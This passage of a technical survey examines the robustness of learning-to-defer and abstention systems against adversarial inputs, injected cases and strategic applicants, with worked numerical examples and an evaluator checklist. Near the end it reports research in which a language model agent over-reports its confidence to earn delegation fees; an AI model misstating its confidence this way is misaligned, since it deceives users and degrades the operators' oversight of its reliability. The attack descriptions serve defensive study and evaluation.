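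excess worst-case loss ≤ K · excess surrogate loss.

Both excesses are measured against the best choice for each case separately. The bound requires a class of rules that treats all decision-makers alike. For every input, the class must also contain a rule whose scores stay in the same order, at least ρ apart, under every permitted change.

For the usual logistic loss, the paper gives K as log 2, or about 0.69, but its proof supports only the reciprocal, about 1.44. If one decision-maker is always wrong and the other is always right, a rule that always picks the first has an excess worst-case loss of 1 and an excess surrogate loss of 0.69. The inequality therefore fails with K = 0.69 and holds with K = 1.44.

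A more serious difficulty is that there may be no single rule that makes the best choice for every case. Suppose an easy case and a hard case are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same input. The rule must send that input to one decision-maker. If the attacker can't change the rule's decision on either case, then both cases must go to that same decision-maker, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

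If all easy and hard cases were this close, the best rule under SARD's worst-case loss would never defer. Its error would be 10% instead of 7%, and this minimizability gap would remain even if the class contained every possible function. Montreuil and colleagues' claim that the gap vanishes for such a class is true for ordinary losses, but it holds here only if cases that need different decision-makers are far enough apart.

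The guarantee for the smooth loss used in training is weaker still. Its bound subtracts the minimum of the idealised loss, which is lower than the minimum of the smooth one. In the running example, even with perfect training and scores that no attacker can change, the bound allows 14 points of extra error, more than the three points of accuracy that deferral adds. The proof also requires ν to be at least 1/ρ. In the main image experiment, ρ is 1 and ν is 0.01, so the bound doesn't apply to the loss used there.

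### Why consistency certifies no single input

Even a perfect consistency bound would apply only to the training objective, an average over cases. That average can be low even when an attacker can change the decision on some cases, and the bound does not identify them.

Certifying one scan requires proving an upper limit on how far any permitted change can move its scores. If the expert leads by 0.69 and the limit is 0.5, the decision is safe. SARD's training can't supply this limit because it looks for harmful changes with projected gradient descent, a search by repeated small steps that may miss the largest movement. Even a certified routing decision can lead to a wrong answer, since the expert still errs on 15% of the hard cases.

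### The experiments with a fixed model

The main test used CIFAR-100. The attacker could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Three simulated experts were right 94% of the time on their own classes and guessed on the rest. The weak expert knew only five of the 100 classes. The table gives accuracy for the standard method, SARD and the targeted decision-maker working alone.

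| Attack | Standard | SARD | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% | |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% | |
| Towards the model | 61.1% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Towards expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% | 45.1% |
| Towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% | 5.8% |

Targeted attacks made the standard rule send almost every case to the decision-maker the attacker chose. The rule's accuracy fell nearly to that decision-maker's own, although no decision-maker had changed. SARD largely prevented this, but it was 5.8 points less accurate than the standard rule on unaltered images, which is about half of the 11.8 points that standard deferral added to the model's 61.0% accuracy.

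Under untargeted attack, SARD's 49.8% is worse than never deferring, so the best choice depends on what share of inputs an attacker alters. If the attacks are untargeted and can't change the model's answers, the standard method is best when they affect less than about 15% of inputs. SARD is best between 15% and 35%, and above that, letting the model answer everything is best.

The accuracies under attack may also be too high. An untargeted attack should find the most harmful change, but it reduced the standard method's accuracy only to 17.2%, while an attack that steered cases to the weak expert reduced it to 13.4%. The untargeted attack therefore missed more harmful changes. SARD's 49.8% is likewise only an upper limit on its accuracy against the strongest attacker.

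SARD did better on the other two tasks. For California house prices, both methods had a typical error of 0.17 on unaltered data. Attacks raised the standard method's error to between 0.21 and 0.41, but SARD's stayed at 0.17 to 0.18, below the 0.27 of the model alone. In object detection on Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, untargeted attacks lowered the standard method's score from 44.4 to 9.7 and SARD's from 43.9 to 39.0.

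### Training the model and the rule together

SARD leaves the model out of the attack on the grounds that developers can protect it separately. This is harder to justify when one network both classifies and defers, as with the 2020 loss. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that change the predicted label as well as the routing. Its worst-case loss no longer includes experts the attacker cannot reach, because it sums over only the reachable actions. This sum is still larger than the loss from any single change, and the consistency theorem applies only to the sum.

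The table compares their defence with standard training. The targeted attacks steered each input towards a randomly chosen label or expert.

| Data and method | Unaltered | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Skin images, standard | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| Skin images, robust | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |

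The trade-off for robustness varies widely between the two image datasets. The robust system becomes the better choice on CIFAR-10 only when untargeted attacks affect about 22% of inputs, compared with 4% on the skin images. On data about crime in US communities, where the system predicts a number, the robust method's error on unaltered inputs was about a fifth higher than the standard method's.

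Training also takes much more computation, because the search runs separately for every possible action. With ten classes, three experts and 40 search steps, one pass through the data takes 521 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Both papers tested their defences only with projected gradient descent, and the later one doesn't compare its method with SARD because the settings differ. Neither reports a test in which outsiders tried to break the defence.

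### What to ask for before relying on it

Both guarantees cover only changes within γ. A cropped photograph or a rewritten patient history can lie far outside that distance and still look ordinary. Other methods are needed for inputs chosen without a distance limit and for people who change their own features for gain. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* allows the first case, as long as right answers follow a fixed rule.

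The theorems also assume that experts answer an altered input as they would the original. This is plausible for a radiologist looking at a scan with invisible changes, but less so if the expert is another neural network. Apart from the attack, the theorems make the usual assumptions that the experts are fixed and there is a single distribution. The loss therefore does not account for fatigue when an attacker floods the expert with cases, and a perfectly robust rule will keep deferring to an expert whom the model now outperforms.

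An evaluator should therefore ask the developer for the following:

1. A reason why γ, and the way of measuring distance, match what an attacker could do to real inputs.
2. Accuracy on unaltered and attacked inputs, next to the accuracy of never deferring under the same attacks. Where attackers can alter the model's answers, the attacks should aim at those too.
3. Attacks by people who know the defence, using several search methods and starting points. A case should count as right only if the system gets it right under every attack.
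4. The number of cases each expert receives under attack, and a limit on that number which doesn't depend on the deferral rule.
5. The experts' real answers to a sample of altered inputs, to check that the changes don't affect them.
6. A certificate for the individual input, if the service promises that nobody can alter a particular decision.
7. A repeat of these tests after any change of expert or case mix, or after retraining.

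If attacks are rare, the standard rule with a firm limit on each expert's workload may be the better choice, because SARD's 5.8-point loss on unaltered CIFAR-100 inputs occurs even if no one attacks the system.

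## Inputs chosen without limit by an adversary

SARD and similar defences cover only inputs within a fixed distance γ of a real case, but many attackers ignore such limits. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of people who post explicit images, who may put a large coloured rectangle over part of a picture to get it past a filter. The paper's guarantees hold for any inputs, provided the system may refuse to answer some of them.

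### Why the system must be able to refuse

No classifier can guarantee accuracy on arbitrary inputs, because they may include cases absent from its training data, such as COVID-19 scans for a model trained before 2019. An attacker can also repeat a single error. The model in the running example is wrong on 5% of easy cases, so anyone who finds one of those misclassified cases and submits it 1,000 times causes 1,000 errors.

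A refusal rule fixed in advance doesn't stop an attacker from repeating a single error. If the service refuses every case on which the model is less than 90% confident, the attacker looks for an error made with 95% confidence and repeats it. The system therefore has to examine the incoming cases, without their correct answers, before it decides which to refuse.

How many cases it needs depends on how flexible its rules are. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of yes-or-no rules shatters a set of cases if every possible labelling of those cases is produced by some rule in the class. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules "positive if the score is at least t", one for each threshold t, have d = 1, because they can give a single case either label, but no threshold makes the lower of two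 scores positive and the higher one negative. Linear rules on nine features have d = 10.

### Refusing cases in a batch

In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, the developer has n labelled training cases from normal use and n unlabelled test cases. An attacker who knows the model may have replaced any number of the test cases. One fixed rule from a known class gives the right answers in both sets. The system should give few wrong answers on the test cases and refuse few normal cases. It can't also be guaranteed to refuse few test cases, because the attacker may have replaced all of them.

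Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training cases.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with h on every training case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test cases.
3. If there is one, refuse every case on which the two disagree, and search again, counting only disagreements on the remaining cases.
4. When no rival is left, answer the remaining cases with h.

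The right rule is a possible rival because it agrees with h on the training cases. The search therefore could not have stopped if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test cases and the system had not refused them. The system rarely refuses normal cases because every rival agreed with h on all n training cases and so seldom disagrees with it on new cases of the same kind.

With d = 10 and n = 10,000 cases in each set, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee with 95% confidence that wrong answers make up at most 17% of the batch and that the system refuses at most 17% of normal cases. With a million cases in each set, both figures fall to 2%. They also prove that no algorithm can beat the underlying rate, √(d/n), by more than logarithmic factors. They tested a variant on handwritten letters, using one test set that repeated the classifier's errors many times and another that included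 capitals, which were absent from training. The variant was highly accurate, and it refused mostly the repeated errors in the first set and the capitals in the second.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a better rate by charging a fixed cost c for every refusal instead of separately limiting refusals of normal cases. Their algorithm considers all the rules that fit the training data and chooses the refusals that give the lowest loss if the worst of these rules is the right one. With 95% confidence, the average loss is at most

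c · (share of altered cases) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂ 20) / n.

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the second term is 2.9 percentage points.

This is close to deferral, and Kalai and Kanade mention human intervention as one possible result of a refusal. If an expert handles the refused cases, the cost c is the expert's chance of error plus any consultation cost. With a free expert who is right on 85% of all cases, c is 0.15, so if the attacker has altered 10% of the batch, the bound is 1.5 + 2.9 = 4.4 points. But the bound requires c to be the same for every case. If the attacker picks cases that the expert always gets wrong, each refusal is as bad as a wrong answer from the model.

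Noise in the labels weakens these guarantees. In the running example, even the best classifier is wrong on 10% of cases. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier has an error rate of η, no algorithm can guarantee that its error and refusal rates are both below the order of √η. For η = 10%, √η is about 32%, ignoring constant factors.

### Refusing the whole batch

A cruder system, studied in testable learning with distribution shift, either answers every case in a batch or rejects the whole batch. When it accepts, its answers must be accurate, and it must accept if the test cases come from the training distribution. The certificate for a changed mix of cases is also all-or-nothing, but it requires a limit on the density ratio.

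*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting whole batches is computationally no easier than rejecting individual cases. The proof converts any system that rejects whole batches into one that rejects individual cases. If the batch system accepts the test set, no case needs to be refused. If it rejects the test set, it has distinguished it from the training set, and this yields a test for single cases that is slightly better than guessing.

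Combining many such tests divides the cases into regions. In some regions, the crude system accepts, so the new system can keep its answers. Others consist almost entirely of test cases, and the new system refuses those. The remaining regions contain almost no test cases, so the answers there hardly matter.

The equivalence also means that both tasks are at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, even for linear rules. DNF formulas are ORs of ANDs, and learning them has long been a barrier in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient method for linear rules that works if the developer can choose cases and get the right answers to them before the test cases arrive.

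### A stream with injected cases

Most services have to answer cases one at a time, so Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a stream of T cases in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In each round, an adversary either lets through a random normal case or injects any case it likes. The system answers or refuses, then learns the right answer but never whether the case was injected. One fixed rule determines all the right answers. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but a refusal counts as one only on a normal case.

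If a system has to answer every input, an attacker can make every answer no better than a coin flip by always submitting a score from the middle of the range still in doubt. This is true even for thresholds, where d is only 1. Refusing every doubtful case doesn't solve the problem, because every case is doubtful at the start, so the system would refuse normal cases too.

If the system of Goel and colleagues knows the distribution of normal cases, it makes at most on the order of d² · log T errors, however many cases the adversary injects. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) removes a factor of d from this bound. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the paper's system gives at most 480 wrong answers on any sequence and refuses at most two normal cases on average. This holds even against an adaptive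 adversary.

### How the weighted shattering potential works

The improvement comes from a single measure of the remaining doubt. Let V be the set of rules still in play, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh normal cases. The weighted shattering potential is

Θ(V) = 1 + β · ρ₁(V) + β² · ρ₂(V) + … + β^d · ρ_d(V),

where a larger β means fewer refusals and a higher limit on errors. For each new case, the system takes these steps:

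1. Split V into V₀, the rules that answer no, and V₁, the rules that answer yes.
2. If Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) are both above three quarters of Θ(V), refuse.
3. Otherwise, give the answer whose rules have the larger potential.
4. If that answer was wrong, discard the rules that gave it.

When the rules are thresholds, V is an interval, and its rules disagree only on scores inside it. If a share u of normal cases falls there, the potential is 1 + βu. Suppose β is a million, all normal cases fall inside V at first, and the attacker always submits the score that halves u. The system answers, and in the worst case it is wrong 20 times in a row. After that, u is just under one in a million and the potential is 1.95. The next score would leave a potential of 1.48 whichever side of it the threshold is on. That is more than three quarters of 1.95, so the system refuses. The attacker can submit that score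 forever without causing another error. Normal cases fall into the remaining interval less than once in a million rounds on average.

The general bound on errors follows the same logic. Every wrong answer leaves only the rules with the smaller potential, which is at most three quarters of the previous one. The potential starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, because the right rule stays in V. The number of errors is therefore at most

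d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3),

which is 480 in the example.

For the refusals, let σ_k(V, x) be the probability that V shatters the current case x together with k fresh normal ones. Blanchard and colleagues show that

Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) ≤ Θ(V) + Σ β^k · σ_k(V, x), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

When the system refuses, the left side is more than 1.5 · Θ(V), so the sum on the right must be more than 0.5 · Θ(V). If x is a normal case, then x and the k others are k + 1 normal cases, so σ_k(V, x) averages ρ_{k+1}(V). The sum then averages at most Θ(V) / β. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 0.5 · Θ(V) with a probability of at most 2/β. With β set to a million, the system therefore refuses at most two normal cases on average over a million rounds.

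The earlier algorithm of Goel and colleagues tracked one value of k at a time, with a separate error budget of order k · log T for each. Adding up these budgets gives the factor d². The weights β^k let all values of k share one budget. Raising β to ten million would lower the expected refusals to 0.2 and raise the limit on errors only to 560.

The error limit grows by about 48 for each unit of d. Beyond d = 20,800, it exceeds the million rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Large neural networks generally have a much higher VC dimension than that. Computing the potential also typically takes time exponential in d.

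### When the normal distribution is unknown

In practice, a service has no exact description of its normal cases, only a history that may contain injected ones. If the service estimated the potential from that history, an attacker could manipulate the estimate by submitting many copies of a case whose answer is already clear. The copies would lower the share of doubtful cases in the history without making any normal case clearer.

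Blanchard and colleagues therefore count shattered sets of past cases instead of estimating. A set is shattered if every possible combination of answers to its cases is consistent with the rest of the history. Each shattered set adds to a total called the potential, and older cases carry more weight. Adding copies of a case can't dilute this total, because the system never divides it by the length of the history. The bound on refusals relies on the normal cases arriving in random order. Only a few of them could trigger a refusal if they came last, and random order makes the current normal case no more likely than any other to be one of those few.

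Against an oblivious adversary, the balanced rate is √(d · T) for errors and for refusals of normal cases, or about 3,200 of each in the example, ignoring constants. The explicit bound on errors is about 21,500, or 2.2% of all rounds. The theorem doesn't specify the constant for refusals. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first result for every class with a finite VC dimension. Its balanced rate was T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in the example, ignoring constants and other factors.

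In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that for d = 1, no algorithm can do better than total errors that grow with the square root of the number of rounds. In an example with a million rounds split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, each block has its own 1,000 kinds of case, only one of them positive. The normal cases all come in one random block, the adversary injects the rest, and nothing in the data shows which block is normal. Answering "negative" to a new kind is wrong about once in 1,000 times. Refusing counts as an error only in the normal block, so it also has a one in 1,000 chance of being an error. Either choice adds about 0.001 expected errors per round, so the total is of order 1,000, the square root of a million.

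Blanchard and colleagues extend this lower bound to higher dimensions, where errors and refusals together must total at least √(d · T) / 1,024, which is only three in the example. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, so four times as many rounds mean about twice as many errors in the worst case, but the bounds are too far apart to give a close estimate of the actual number.

An adaptive adversary is harder to handle when the distribution is unknown. Its injections may depend on earlier normal cases, so the proof can no longer reorder those cases without changing the injections. Blanchard and colleagues still obtain nearly the same growth with T for some classes, including linear rules. But for p features, their bound contains the term p⁵ · (log T)⁵, which is about 50 billion for ten features and a million rounds. It is still an open question whether a system can learn every class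 of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary.

### What is missing for deferral

None of the stream results is a deferral guarantee. Yu and Blanchard suggest that a refusal could prompt human review, but their theorems don't cover what happens after the refusal.

The theorems also require the right answers to be free of noise. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that adversarially chosen inputs are interesting mainly in this case. Without a test distribution, something else has to connect the right answers in training with those in use. Noise would mislead the system described above, because when a normal case has an unusual outcome, the system may treat a sensible answer as an error and permanently discard the right rule. In the running example, even the best rule is wrong on 5% of easy cases, so this could happen within the first few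 dozen cases.

The number of cases that reach the human has no limit. Suppose the adversary injects half of the million cases and the system refuses them all. The theorem has no penalty for these 500,000 refusals, but an expert who is right 85% of the time would get 75,000 of them wrong, compared with the model's 480 errors. The expert would probably do worse, since the extra work is tiring and the adversary can choose cases that people find difficult.

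If the service limits the number of refusals, the model has to answer cases it would otherwise refuse once the limit is reached, and the attacker can again make every answer a coin flip by submitting scores from the middle of the doubtful range. If the normal distribution is known, the service could instead discard refused cases unread and lose only two normal ones on average. That might be acceptable for spam, but not in a hospital, where a case from outside the normal distribution may be a real patient with a new disease.

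Limited feedback is another obstacle. Blanchard and colleagues have a version for services that learn the right answer only when the model answers, but its explicit error bound is roughly twice as large, at 44,000. In content moderation, feedback often comes only from the posts that people review, so the system would never find out about its own errors and couldn't discard the rules that caused them.

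### Asking a mentor for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines its guarantee relative to a human mentor. In each round, the system either acts or asks the mentor, who has a fixed way of choosing actions. It sees the mentor's choice only when it asks, and never observes how good an action was. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities over all rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, and the system's regret is how far this chance falls below the mentor's.

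Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a system that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret approaching 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the inputs are random. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action. The system never asks about most of these sections, so it has to guess.

Their positive result needs two assumptions. The first is local generalisation: the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar input, with a loss of at most a constant times the distance between them. The second is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that the system could learn if there were no catastrophic risk. If the adversary can choose any input, even in response to the system, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many errors an adversary can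 force when a system must answer everything. This dimension is infinite for thresholds. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input and that distribution isn't too concentrated. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether it is also enough when the adversary has full control.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and updates the weights by asking the mentor in randomly chosen rounds. It also asks when the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. For n features and T rounds, the regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. With one feature and a million rounds, the regret is 0.01 and the algorithm asks 100,000 questions. With ten features, the regret is 0.52 and it asks about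 720,000 questions, so the mentor would handle most rounds and the system could still be far less safe.

The mentor also has to be almost perfect for the guarantee to be useful. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per round is practically certain to cause one within a million rounds, so matching that record would not make a system safe. A related theorem covers the sum of the payoffs instead of their product, which suits ordinary errors better. But in the running example, a system that matched the expert would be right on 85% of cases, while the model alone reaches 90% and deferral is supposed to beat both.

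*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to actions that permanently change the environment. Regret and the number of questions both still grow more slowly than T.

### A long-run average on any sequence

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no assumptions about the inputs or the right answers. Introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, it gives a set of plausible answers for each case and aims for a chosen share α of sets that miss the right answer, such as 10%. After each round it updates a working level α_t:

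α_{t+1} = α_t + s · (α − miss_t).

Here miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and s is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises the level slightly.

If the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −s and 1 + s, which limits how far the misses can drift from their target. After T rounds, the share of misses differs from α by at most

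(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + s) / (s · T),

where α₁ is the starting level. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used and a start at 10%, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 points after 10,000. In their test on stock prices, the method stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a version with a fixed level missed far too often on Fannie Mae shares.

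A service could let the model answer when the prediction set contains a single answer and defer to the expert otherwise. But the guarantee limits how often sets miss the correct answer across all cases, not among the cases the model answers. Suppose half of the sets contain both possible answers, so they never miss, and the expert gets those cases. The model answers the other half and is wrong 20% of the time. The sets then miss in 10% of all cases, which meets a 10% guarantee.

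Strict control of the average also makes the sets less stable when nothing has changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares such methods with ideal sets that have exactly a 10% chance of missing in every round. On random data, even the ideal sets typically end up about 300 misses away from the target after a million rounds. A method that must stay much closer than that has to change good sets to offset random variation in the number of misses.

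Gui and colleagues prove that this correction does not worsen the rate if the permitted gap between the share of misses and the target shrinks no faster than 1/√T. If the gap must shrink like 1/T, as in the bound above, the number of rounds in which the result differs from that of the ideal sets grows in proportion to T. A deferral rule based on these sets would therefore keep shifting cases between the model and the expert even in stable periods.

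| Guarantee | Inputs | Right answers | Feedback | The human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch abstention | Normal training cases, any test cases | One fixed rule, no noise | Training cases only | Absent, or a fixed cost per refusal |
| Stream abstention | Random normal cases, any injected ones | One fixed rule, no noise | After every case, or every case the model answers | Absent |
| Mentor queries | Any, or not too concentrated, depending on the class | Mentor's actions carry over to similar inputs | Mentor's action, only when asked | Never changes, nearly perfect |
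| Adaptive conformal prediction | Any | Any | After every case | Absent |

Of these four, only mentor queries suit a moderation service that learns the truth about a post only if a person has seen it. The service would have to describe each post with very few features for the mentor-query bound to be useful.

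## People who adapt to the deferral rule

Most people who alter an input want a favorable decision, whereas an attacker wants the system to fail or wants to choose which expert gets a case. A loan applicant who opens a second credit card to improve their credit score, for example, wants the loan for as little money and effort as possible and doesn't care whether the bank's system is accurate. Such a strategic person makes only changes that are worth the money and effort, so a decision-maker who knows how much each change requires can predict them. Some of these changes do no harm, as when a qualified applicant makes their figures look better and is correctly approved.

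### Announcing the rule first

Theorists model this as a game with two moves. The decision-maker announces a rule and commits to it, and each applicant then decides which features to show. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, add the option of abstaining. In their model, applicants can change how they look to the system but not whether they are qualified. In the case they work out in detail, an applicant with true features x who shows features z receives

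1{the model itself approves z} − γ · (distance between x and z)²,

where γ sets the cost of manipulation. Approval is worth 1, so nobody moves further than K = 1/√γ. Review brings the applicant nothing. The decision-maker loses 1 for each wrong answer and c for each case that goes to review. If an expert handles the reviews, c is the expert's chance of error plus any consultation cost.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the best abstention rule never does worse than a system without abstention, whatever the classifier, the applicants or the review cost. This is because the decision-maker can always announce that it will never abstain, and applicants would then behave exactly as they do when abstention doesn't exist. The theorem doesn't cover other abstention rules, which may do worse.

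A second theorem shows that if the classifier approves the people most likely to be qualified, the best rule for strategic applicants can't simply add cases to those answered by the best rule for honest applicants, because any extra approvals would give unqualified people new targets within reach. The theorem still allows a rule that answers some new cases and gives up others, but in the paper's simulations the decision-maker always abstained more when applicants were strategic.

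### A case with one score

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and everyone above 0 is qualified. The model approves scores of 0 or more. If everyone were honest, it would make no errors. But with K = 1, everyone between −1 and 0 raises their score to 0 and gets approved. They make up a quarter of all applicants, so the expected loss is 0.25.

Now suppose the system sends a case to review whenever the observed score is less than T away from 0. An applicant must then show a score of at least T to be approved, so everyone between T − 1 and T raises their score to T.

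| Threshold T | Wrongly approved | Go to review | Loss if c = 0.2 | Loss if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | None | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | None | 25% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

With a review cost of 0.2, the best threshold is 1. No unqualified applicant can move far enough to reach it, and the only loss comes from reviewing the people between −1 and 0. At a threshold of 0.5, review works only as a threat, because everyone it would catch moves out of its range. It still stops half of the unqualified applicants who used to get through, because they can no longer move far enough.

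Between these two thresholds, each small increase in T stops a narrow band of unqualified applicants from manipulating and sends them to review, along with an equally wide band of lower-scoring people whom the larger review zone now includes. Because the increase sends twice as many people to review as it stops, it is worthwhile only if 2c is less than 1. Once c exceeds 0.5, the best threshold halves to 0.5 and the lowest possible loss rises from 0.05 to 0.125. This can happen even with a reviewer who does better than a coin flip, such as one who errs on 30% of cases and costs 0.25 per consultation.

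An operator who keeps the old threshold when c rises to 0.6 has a loss of 0.15, which is 0.10 more than before. Of that increase, 0.075 is unavoidable and 0.025 is regret. The regret is larger if manipulation becomes easier instead. If applicants can move their scores by 1.5 instead of 1, the old threshold gives a loss of 0.15 even with the original reviewer, while the best new threshold would give 0.075, so the regret is 0.075.

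These losses don't include the burden on applicants. At a threshold of 1, every qualified person with a score between 0 and 1 has to inflate it to get an approval they would have received with their true score if everyone were honest. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) describes the same pattern in a related model, where a higher threshold keeps unqualified applicants out but leads qualified ones to manipulate more. The firm has no reason to object to this extra manipulation, since it wants to accept the qualified applicants anyway.

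### When review is worth something to the applicant

Everyone who goes to review at the threshold of 1 has a negative score, and the model would have rejected them correctly. The symmetric threshold causes these unnecessary reviews. Another theorem by Alkarmi and colleagues shows that the decision-maker can treat rejected cases as it would treat honest ones, because nobody alters their features in order to be rejected. In the example, the system could reject every score below 0, review scores from 0 to 1 and approve the rest. Qualified applicants would raise their scores to 1, unqualified applicants would not find it worthwhile to do so, and the loss would be zero at any review cost.

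In the paper's model, the reviewer matters only through c, because a review can never end in approval. Suppose instead that reviewers can approve applicants, as in a deferral system, and that the expert gets 20% of reviews wrong in either direction. An unqualified applicant less than √0.2 ≈ 0.45 below 0 will then raise their score to 0 for a 20% chance of approval. Qualified applicants below about 0.55 will no longer raise their scores to 1, because review already gives them an 80% chance. A quarter of all applicants go to review, and the loss is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. If the expert's error rate doubles to 40%, the loss doubles to 0.10. The threat of review deters people only as long as they expect the reviewer to catch them, so the guarantee still depends on a stable expert.

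The results also require the decision-maker to know how far applicants can move. The classifier stays fixed, and the worked example has only one feature.

### Decision-makers who shade their confidence

Many deferral rules rely on the model's own reported confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a case where the model gains from the decision. An AI agent observes whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence to a user. The user either delegates the task for a fee or does it herself, which takes more effort but always works. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees whether it can do a task only if she delegates it.

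Consistently honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. A strategic agent would then make a false high report, since it would lose nothing by doing so.

An agent gains from over-reporting its confidence when the fee it earns now outweighs the damage to its reputation. Suppose the agent succeeds on 20% of hard tasks, and a single failure would end the user's trust. If it falsely reports high confidence, it has an 80% chance of losing its next fee. If the current fee is worth more to it than 80% of the next one, it claims high confidence on every hard task. A more patient agent does so only some of the time. The agents that users trust most always over-report, because their reputations would survive a failure.

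Under-reporting has a different attraction. A rejected agent produces no outcome, so it leaves no evidence against itself. But claiming low confidence on an easy task pays only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. Let h be the share of honest agents, and let s(hard) and s(easy) be the rates at which strategic agents report high confidence on hard and easy tasks. High reports stop being a good sign only if they are at least as common on hard tasks as on easy ones:

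(1 − h) · s(hard) ≥ h + (1 − h) · s(easy).

The left side is at most 1 − h and the right side is at least h, so h can't exceed one half. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, and strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the report only by outnumbering the honest ones. This limit doesn't depend on the fee or the reward.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the game widened the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. When the model stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time if the researchers only asked for its confidence, and 74.0% of the time in the game.

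Suppose the vendor of the model in the running example earns a fee for every case the model handles. The rule defers a case whenever the model's confidence score is below the expert's accuracy of 85%. Scores that match the model's accuracy would be 95% on easy cases and 70% on hard ones. If the model instead gives a score of 95% on 56% of the hard cases, the rule no longer defers those cases. The system's accuracy falls from 93% to 91.3%, although neither the model nor the expert has become less accurate.

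Recalibrating the reports doesn't help. Cases reported at 95% now turn out right 91.9% of the time, which is still above 85%, so an operator who knows about the exaggeration would still leave them with the model. Arghal and colleagues found a similar result in their game. A trusting user lost 68% of the gains from delegation because of the language model's behaviour, and 71% of that loss came from missing information that no user could recover, however sceptical.

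The operator can avoid the problem by estimating p(x) from the features and checked outcomes, without using the model's own report. In the example, the operator would find that the model is right on only 70% of hard cases. The operator could also reward accurate reports, but Arghal and colleagues cite work showing that some such schemes lose their guarantee when the forecaster has a stake in the decision.

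### Experts with interests of their own

Human experts also respond to incentives, so a drop in accuracy that looks like fatigue may be a choice to make less effort. Most of the theory concerns people who work alongside an AI system. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a person who chooses how much effort to put into finding the best option, while an AI finds it with probability E. The benefit of extra effort is proportional to 1 − E if the AI has the final say and to 1 − E·β if the person does, where β measures how well the AI's choice suits the person. With E = 0.8 and β = 0.5, these are 0.2 and 0.6. People try harder when they have the final say, but in both cases they try less as E rises, so an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have.

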